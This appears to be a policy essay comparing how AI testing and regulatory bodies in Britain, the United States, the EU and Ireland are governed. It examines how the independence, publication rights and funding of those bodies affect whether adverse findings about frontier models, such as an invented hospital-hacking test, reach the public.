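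The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes making AISI an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, but opposes making it a regulator. AISI would develop methods for testing models, promote international standards and support outside assessments of developers.

Taken together, these proposals would work roughly like this:

1. Ministers decide how much risk is acceptable and defend that decision in Parliament. They might decide, for example, that no model on sale in Britain may give a beginner substantial help in making a dangerous virus.
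2. The regulator requires the developer to hand over the model and its safety evidence before release.
3. AISI tests the model and writes down what it found.
4. The regulator compares AISI's findings with the developer's evidence and the ministers' limit. It then allows the release, sets conditions or blocks it.
5. Ministers answer to Parliament for the limit, and the regulator explains its decision.

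One advantage of this division is that testers do not have to defend a ban. A body that both tests and decides has an incentive not to report a serious fault it finds after approving a model, because the fault would show that its approval was wrong. Separate testers can report the fault without admitting a mistake. A regulator can also conclude that a model's benefits justify its dangers without asking anyone to understate the dangers.

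### Where a finding could get lost

When work is divided between bodies, findings can be lost each time they are passed on. The regulator would know only what AISI sent it. If AISI's managers softened the wording, the regulator might never learn how badly a model's safeguards had failed. A law could prevent this by requiring that the regulator receive the testers' full results at the same time as ministers.

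The next difficulty is comparing a test result with a limit. Mythos Preview, for example, completed AISI's simulated attack on an undefended network in three of ten attempts. Whether that exceeds an "acceptable" risk of cyberattack depends on how much danger to real companies someone infers from that result. An official could play down the danger at this stage without changing AISI's finding. AISI's testers should therefore have to say whether they think a model exceeds the limit, even though the regulator makes the decision.

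Ministers could also change the limit after seeing an awkward result. They may have honest reasons, since some early limits will probably be wrong, but they should have to announce the change and explain it to Parliament before the regulator applies it.

The regulator might publish its decision without the test results, so readers would learn that a model had met British requirements but not by how much.

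Creating a separate regulator would not by itself make AISI independent of ministers. AISI has been in the prime minister's office since July 2026, so under the committee's plan the government would both set the limit and employ the people who measure models against it. A fully independent regulator would still rely on those measurements.

In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, the crossbench peer Lord Tarassenko warned that a future government could repurpose AISI or shut it down "overnight" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). His private member's bill would have made AISI an independent statutory body that tests models before and after release and advises both the government and Parliament, but it did not win debating time in the ballot for such bills. Burnham's reorganisation in July was friendlier to AISI than the one Tarassenko feared, but it did not need Parliament's approval either.

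Tarassenko's plan did not need a new regulator. An independent AISI would advise on whether a model was safe to use, and ministers could ban the model, if necessary through "Henry VIII powers", which let them change an Act of Parliament by regulation. The plan would protect AISI's advice better than the decision on a ban, because Parliament would hear the advice directly but ministers could still ignore it.

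### The government's position

In the 2024 King's Speech, which set out its programme for Parliament, Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful AI models. By June 2026 it had changed its approach. Baroness Lloyd, then a minister in the business and technology departments, told the Lords that the government wanted to regulate most AI systems "at the point of use", through regulators that already understood their sectors. In January the government had asked 19 regulators for plans to enable safe innovation with AI.

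Relying on existing sector regulators makes sense for a tool that reads medical scans, since a medicines regulator knows much more about patients than a new AI regulator would. It works less well for an unreleased model. It was not obvious which sector regulator should respond to the Hugging Face incident. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, asked Lloyd what would happen in a field with no competent regulator. Lord Watson, from Lloyd's own party, objected that the most serious risks arise while companies are developing models.

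Burnham's government has been more open to new rules but slow to choose any. In September Narayan told Byrne that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which commits him to very little. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported on 8 October that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Five days later, senior officials told Byrne's committee that the government had still not decided how or when to act, according to Byrne's statement on the UK Parliament website.

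On 30 November Burnham responded indirectly to the committee's report when Byrne questioned him in the Liaison Committee. He set out the four principles behind his proposed Manchester Compact and suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies. He also said that people at the leading companies, including Anthropic, had told him they were worried about the lack of guardrails.

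In his transcript, Byrne welcomes the principles as an echo of his committee's report. The comparison is fair on transparency and outside checks. But Burnham described nothing like the committee's proposed power to halt a model, and did not say whether his independent experts would come from AISI, private evaluators or a new regulator.

Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in December in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. There is a good case for this order, since most frontier models come from abroad. But other governments may refuse to agree or take years to decide, while Parliament could act alone next spring to give AISI a right to publish.

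By convention, the government has two months to reply to a select committee, so its formal response to Byrne's report is due in mid-January 2027. There was no sign of one in early December.

### Two bills and a second committee

Lord Holmes first introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in 2023. It would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, find gaps between them and monitor systemic risks, according to his *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026). Existing regulators would keep their responsibilities, which addresses much of the concern about duplication. Lord Harper opposes a single AI regulator and instead wanted a short law directing existing regulators to follow common principles.

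Holmes cites Ada Lovelace Institute research in which 89% of the public supported an independent regulator. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, told the Lords that this meant a regulator with enforcement powers. The three jobs in Holmes's summary of his proposed authority do not include stopping a model, so the public may want a stronger body.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights also complained that no single body coordinates AI regulation. It called for a new oversight body to regulate the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). The problems the committee cited include sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places. A regulator designed mainly for those problems would need lawyers and equality specialists more than people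 who can test a model's knowledge of viruses.

The much more drastic Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would ban the development of any AI system that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill and the Labour MP Alex Sobel agreed to propose it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

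ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would also criminalise work on getting AI systems to do AI research largely by themselves. Companies are already using AI to build their next models, as AISI told Burnham in November, so the ban could quickly affect laboratories in London.

ControlAI's bill gives the main monitoring and rule-making powers to a secretary of state. Before making rules on the precautions developers must take, the minister would have to give Parliament an assessment of the evidence for them, then review that assessment at least every six months. This would provide useful accountability, but the minister would choose which evidence to present. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a separate ControlAI brief, proposes an independent regulator with a board, a scientific advisory group and the power to shut models down. That design would give testers more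 protection than the bill does.

Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported on 8 September that the government had refused to support the bill but had not ruled out narrower measures on national security risks. Without government support, the bill has little chance of becoming law.

### Ireland's AI office

Ireland has divided the job of enforcing its part of the AI Act among 15 existing regulators and needs an office to coordinate them. The new AI Office of Ireland would do this, but it would not supervise frontier models, which the Act leaves to the European Commission.

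On 9 June 2026 a committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, recommended making the AI office a standalone state agency with its own budget and enough technical experts. The government had planned to put it inside the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, according to FoxxeLabs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026), which is based on a report by the broadcaster RTÉ. The recommendation was one of 39 in the committee's second interim report on AI.

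The department raises the same worry as the US Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Many multinational companies run their European operations from Ireland, and a department responsible for enterprise has good reason to keep them happy. EU law requires national authorities to act independently, but that may be difficult for an official who shares a minister with the people trying to attract a company's investment.

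The government had already published an outline of its bill in February, and the Dáil, the lower house, was due to debate the bill on 24 June, 15 days after the committee reported. The Oireachtas' *Bill Digest Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) describes a law that provides for the office, the other authorities, a system for deciding cases, and criminal penalties. The office would therefore have a statutory basis, which AISI lacks. The committee's advice came late, given that the office had to be ready by 1 August, and it is unclear from these dates whether ministers accepted it.

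The committee's request for a separate budget matters because a statute alone would not stop the department from pressuring the office through its funding and staff.

### Trust and scarce experts

The main objection to a British regulator is that developers could trust AISI less. If AISI's findings went to a regulator that could block a launch, a company's engineers would have reason to be as guarded with AISI as with the regulator. Lord Young, a Conservative, argued in the Lords that Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to AISI showed that companies already have a commercial incentive to take safety seriously.

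Some loss of candour seems likely. A law could limit this loss by letting AISI keep its working conversations with engineers private while requiring it to send the regulator its test results and conclusions. Compulsory access would also make AISI less dependent on companies' goodwill. Anthropic cooperated over Mythos in the spring of 2026, but a company in financial trouble might be less willing to cooperate if its model failed AISI's tests.

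The shortage of experts is a more practical objection. Britain would struggle to staff a second laboratory like AISI, and the EU's AI Office has had trouble staffing even one. The few people with the right experience also move between government and the AI companies. Onwurah complained in her letter that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. She called this "a clear conflict of interest". Strict rules against such moves would protect a new regulator from capture, but they would also leave it fewer people to hire.

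The regulator could order tests from AISI rather than run its own laboratory, and employ a smaller group of specialists to question the results. The specialists would have to be skilled enough to notice a weak test or a suspiciously mild conclusion, and senior enough to send the work back.

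## One adverse finding followed through each design

In this invented case, a review body in the developer's home country finds, two weeks before a new model's launch, that the model gives serious help with cyberattacks. In six of ten attempts, it guided a tester with no hacking experience through a break-in at a copy of a small hospital's computer network. The developer disputes the finding, saying that the copy had no security staff to notice the attack and that a rival's model already on sale can do much the same. The government wants the launch to go ahead because the developer has promised to build a data centre.

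This comparison assumes the testers' adverse finding is correct. AISI, CAISI, the classified process under the June 2026 order and the EU's AI Office could each face such a case. The comparison also includes two imaginary bodies, an independent commission that licenses AI models, as the NRC licenses American reactors, and a board that publishes findings but can't block anything, like the NTSB.

### Access and testing

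With AISI, CAISI or the security agencies, the developer could have prevented the finding by withholding the model from the testers. It could also end the tests when the testers ask for another week to rule out a fluke. Under the classified process, the testers' 30 days of early access might already be over by then.

The developer could tell the AI Office that the AI Act doesn't cover a model that isn't yet on the market. A court would need much longer than two weeks to settle that argument, so the Office might have no finding by launch day. The commission would be in a stronger position, because a developer that refused access would get no licence. The board could issue a subpoena, but the developer could contest it in court until after the launch.

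A government could prevent the finding more quietly by keeping the test from being run, so there is no result to dispute. The prime minister's office could move AISI's hacking team to work on fraud. The Commission could leave the test out of the AI Office's annual plan. In the United States, the White House budget office could bar the commission or the board from spending money on that kind of test.

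### Write-up

The testers report in their draft that the model helped a beginner break into a hospital network in six attempts out of ten. A softer version, also true, might be that the model "showed some ability to assist with intrusion under artificial conditions". The report should include the developer's point about the missing security staff, as AISI did with a similar caveat about Mythos Preview, but that point should not replace the result.

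AISI's director could choose the softer version to please the prime minister's staff or to keep access to the developer's next model. CAISI's acting director could do the same, or a White House official could suggest the softer version if CAISI staff do report informally to the White House. In the classified process, few people would see both versions. The AI Office's draft would pass through the head of the Office, the director-general of DG CONNECT and other interested departments, and any of them could ask for changes.

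The commission's chair could pressure its staff, but the other four members could ask for the original draft. One of them could object publicly, as Akira Ishiwatari did in Japan. At the board, technical staff would write the factual report. The developer's engineers could correct mistakes in it but not veto it. The company could make its case about the rival's model in a separate statement.

### Publication

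AISI could publish the finding that week if the prime minister allowed it. CAISI would first need to know whether the June instruction to stop publishing still applied. The security agencies have no duty to tell the public anything, and the AI Office's testers have no right to publish against the European commissioners' wishes. At the commission, a majority of members would decide whether to publish, and a president who had dismissed the opposition members could expect a friendlier majority.

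The board would have the strongest duty to publish, but its report might come too late. If the law required a factual report within 30 days of launch, the report could appear six weeks after the testers found the problem, by which time hospitals would have been exposed for a month. A short warning on launch day, with the full report to follow, would suit this case better.

The developer could also include the finding in its own system card, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with faults AISI discovered, but it would have less reason to include a finding it disputes.

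### Decision

Under two of the designs, the reviewing body could legally stop the launch. The independent American commission could refuse a licence, and the European Commission could keep the model off the market if it had preliminary evidence of an infringement and saw an urgent risk. But a president could pressure the American commission's members, and the European commissioners could themselves decide that the data centre mattered more.

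Nobody has to respond to AISI or the security agencies, and Transformer points out that no one in the US government or at the AI companies legally has to listen to CAISI. Ministers would have to answer the board, but under a 90-day limit like the NTSB's they could wait until about 11 weeks after the launch.

A government can often find a way to stop a model it objects to, as the US Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Fable. It is much harder to make a government use the same power against a model it likes.

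### Retaliation

After the launch, the developer could punish AISI or CAISI by withholding its next model. The British and American governments could also replace the heads of these bodies. The European Commission could move the AI Office's director to another post or let a tester's contract expire.

American commissioners and board members would have weaker protection from dismissal than their statutes suggest. Members of at least eight independent agencies sued over their dismissals before the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service. Alvin Brown of the NTSB also sued, and lost in October 2026.

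The NTSB has continued to speak out since the dismissals. In August 2026 it reported that air traffic controllers never heard the crew of Marine One, the president's helicopter, warn that they were about to take off, although other recordings confirmed the calls (CBS News, *Marine One's warning calls before mishap went unheard*, 2026). In November its head pressed for safety fixes before the Army resumed practice flights near Washington's Reagan airport (Carter, *NTSB chief presses for safety fixes before Army resumes flights near DCA*, 2026). The NTSB was willing to embarrass two parts of the government, though neither report blamed the president.

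Politicians can also leave the officials in place and reduce the body's powers. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni, 2022) examines how European politicians have publicly questioned the powers of independent regulators after conflicts with them in fields such as energy. It also examines when this leads to changes in the law. An AI body that delayed a popular launch could face the same reaction.

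### The designs compared

The table gives each design's answers to the six questions as of 6 December 2026. L marks an answer based on law, including published orders and the absence of any legal duty. P marks an answer based on practice, including credible news reports, and I marks an inference. For the commission and the board, the letters apply to answers about the NRC and the NTSB, and extending those answers to AI is itself an inference.

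| Design | Who appoints and dismisses the head? | Who pays? | How does it get access? | Who approves publication? | Who must respond? | Who can abolish or move it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Ministers and officials (P) | Ministers (P) | Developer's consent (P) | AISI, unless the prime minister objects (I) | Nobody (L) | The prime minister (P) |
| CAISI | Commerce Department, with White House involvement (P) | Congress, each year (L) | Developer's consent (P) | The administration (P) | Nobody (L) | The administration (I) |
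| Classified process | The president (P) | The agencies, with no new money (L) | Developer's consent, for up to 30 days (L) | The agencies and the White House (I) | Nobody (L) | The president, by a new order (I) |
| AI Office | The Commission (L) | The EU budget (L) | Legal demand, though disputed before launch (L) | The Commission (L) | Nobody (L) | The Commission can move it, but only lawmakers can end its task (L) |
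| Independent commission | The president, with the Senate's consent to appointments (L); protection from dismissal probably no longer works (I) | Industry fees, within limits set by Congress (L) | A condition of the licence (L) | The members (I) | The developer, to get its licence (L) | Congress (L) |
| Findings-only board | The president, with the Senate's consent to appointments (L) | Congress (L) | Subpoena (L) | Staff for the facts, members for the conclusions (P) | The responsible cabinet secretary, within 90 days (L) | Congress (L) |

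Almost nothing in AISI's row is set by law, so a new prime minister could change most of the answers without asking Parliament. An L is not always a strong protection, because the classified process rests on an executive order, which the president can replace at any time.

### Whether stronger statutes produce more independence

Political scientists have tested whether formal independence leads to actual independence, mainly among European regulators in fields such as energy, medicines and financial markets.

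Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, traced the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries. They could not observe ministers' private threats and favours, so they inferred political control from how often a regulator got a new head within six months of a change of government and how quickly its heads turned over in general. They combined these measures into a score for actual independence and compared it with a score for the protections in each regulator's statute.

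The second score drew on Hanretty and Koop's earlier paper, *Measuring Regulators' Statutory Independence* (2011), which covered 175 regulators worldwide. They left out the method of appointing the head because it did not fit reliably with the other protections. A rule against the head holding another public post was the best single sign of a protective statute. CAISI would have failed that test in November 2026, when Arvind Raman was running both the center and NIST.

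Regulators with stronger statutes were modestly more independent in practice. A regulator whose statute was one standard deviation stronger scored about 0.2 higher for actual independence, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.82. The average regulator got a new head after 9% of changes of government, and the researchers' estimates imply that the stronger statute would lower that by about four percentage points. A similar improvement in a country's rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had about twice the effect on the overall score. That fits the American experience since 2025, when commissioners found that a statute protected them only as long as the president and the courts respected it.

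The result is also fragile. Before the researchers adjusted for differences between countries, the correlation between statutes and behaviour was only 0.03. When they counted new heads within nine or twelve months instead of six, the statute's effect was no longer statistically significant even by a lenient standard.

Job changes are a rough measure of independence, too. A head who stays for 15 years may be independent or just obedient. AISI's change of director within about two months of Burnham becoming prime minister would count as a sign of political control under this method, even though the previous director was only interim and there is no report that Burnham forced a change. The study also did not measure independence from companies.

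Stronger statutory protections for a regulator's independence may also lead governments to appoint more people with party ties. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) examined about 700 senior appointments at more than 100 regulators in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. People with ties to a governing party received 14% of the appointments in the fifth made under the weakest protections and 35% in the fifth made under the strongest. After adjustments for factors such as the regulator's size and age and its country or field, the estimated chance of such an appointment rose from 3% at the lowest level of protection to 26–28% at the highest.

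A government that can't give a regulator orders has more to gain from appointing a head who already shares its views. The share of appointees with party ties varied widely by country: 12% in Britain, and none in Denmark or Finland. The study doesn't prove that appointees with ties favoured the government, since they can still be competent and willing to resist pressure. It could also have missed ties that never became public.

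A companion study, Ennser-Jedenastik's *Credibility vs. Control*, found a clearer benefit from strong statutes. Regulator heads with ties to the opposition were less likely to lose their jobs where statutory protections were strong than where they were weak.

A strong statute would make it harder to remove a head who published the hospital finding, but it would also give the government more reason to appoint someone who wouldn't publish it. None of these studies looked at AI testers or checked whether unwelcome reports were published unaltered, so they are only indirect evidence about the invented case.

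### Closeness to power and candour

In the invented case, AISI's director could tell the prime minister's staff about the hospital test the same afternoon. The prime minister might then call the developer and get the launch delayed by a month. The head of a more distant body without legal powers might wait a month for a meeting. CAISI's lack of influence over the decisions on Mythos and Fable supports this argument.

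But an adviser who wants to keep that access has a reason not to embarrass the prime minister. Suppose the prime minister offers to delay the launch if AISI stays quiet about why. A sensible director might accept, because a month of repairs could protect hospitals better than a report would. But the public couldn't check whether the repairs worked, and the director might expect to make the same bargain next time. Hanretty and Koop treat a regulator as less independent if it takes politicians' preferences into account, even when nobody threatens it. Their figures on job changes can't directly measure whether a regulator does this.

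The same dispute has arisen over CAISI's reported links to the White House. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts", while supporters of the change thought it could bring CAISI more prominence and money.

Experience so far does not show that closeness to political leaders always reduces candour. AISI published an embarrassing report about its own test a month after moving into the prime minister's office, while CAISI published less as the White House became more involved. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, part of the US Transportation Department, publishes its crash-test data. Control over publication probably matters more than distance from political leaders. If a law fixed what AISI had to publish and when, its director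 could still advise the prime minister privately but could not offer to withhold the report.

### Hiring from developers

To check the developer's claim that a rival's model is just as dangerous, the review body needs testers who can get the best performance out of both. A less experienced tester might conclude that the rival's model was safe when it had failed at a task only because someone had set up a software tool badly. Most people with the necessary skill have worked for an AI company. AISI's chief scientist and CAISI's head of AI safety both used to work for leading developers.

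A tester who used to work at the company may also have friends there, own shares in it or hope to return for a much higher salary. Any of these could make the tester lenient without anyone offering a favour. Ambition can also make a tester stricter, because finding a fault everyone else missed is a good way to impress a future employer. A tester who came from a rival company might be too harsh.

A former employee's conclusion is therefore more convincing when it goes against the old employer. If the lead tester left the developer last year and still considers the hospital result serious, the company can't easily dismiss that judgment as uninformed. Someone without ties to the company should check the result if the tester considers it minor.

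A complete ban on such hires would exclude too many experts, but a narrower rule could require staff to sell their shares and keep them off their former employer's models for a year. The European Commission already looks at outside experts' contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Even a narrow rule could hurt a small team by excluding the person who best understood the model under test. The NTSB's method would reduce this problem by letting the developer's own engineers help establish the facts but not judge the danger.

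Rules about company ties would not cover the political appointments that Ennser-Jedenastik found. A declaration of interests should therefore list recent work for a party or minister as well as shares and past jobs.

### Telling justified secrecy from suppression

Parts of the hospital finding should stay secret. The exact instructions that got past the model's safeguards would help attackers until the developer blocked those instructions. Details of an unrepaired flaw in the hospital's software would help attackers whichever model they used. Reviewers also need to keep some test questions secret, and an intelligence agency may need to conceal how it learned about a foreign hacking method.

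These reasons justify withholding at most part of the finding. The review body could safely publish the date of the test, the success rate, the lack of security staff and whether the developer had fixed the safeguards. Naming the model is riskier, because attackers might then choose it over others. Before launch, when few people can use the model, withholding its name for a few days does little harm. After launch, attackers can test the model themselves, and hospitals need the warning more.

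An outsider can't judge the missing passages directly but can ask five questions about them:

1. Does the body admit that something is missing? If it lists every model it tests, people will notice when a report never appears.
2. Who asked for the cut, and why? A tester's request to remove attack instructions is more reassuring than a developer's request to remove "sensitive information".
3. When does the secrecy end? It could end when the developer repairs the fault, or after 90 days unless someone independent agrees to an extension. If anyone can download the model, the danger may last much longer because nobody can repair every copy.
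4. Has anyone independent of the developer and the government read the full version? A legislative committee with security clearance could confirm that the public summary was fair.
5. Does the body apply the same rule to welcome and unwelcome findings?

In the invented case, a justified notice could say that the model had failed a hacking test and that the testers had removed the attack instructions but would publish them after the repair. If ministers suppressed the finding, the public would probably see nothing. The first question is therefore the most important, and existing bodies do badly on it. AISI had tested 22 models when Raconteur described its work, but had not named them. The security agencies have not even published the number of models they have reviewed under the June order.

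CAISI does badly on the last question. In July 2026 it published how readily GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, would build working attacks, even though anyone can download the model and nobody can recall the copies. If security concerns did not prevent that report, they should not prevent a similar one about an American model whose developer can still improve its safeguards. CAISI's agreements with American developers may require confidentiality, but that would be a commercial reason not to publish, and the administration could say so without helping attackers.
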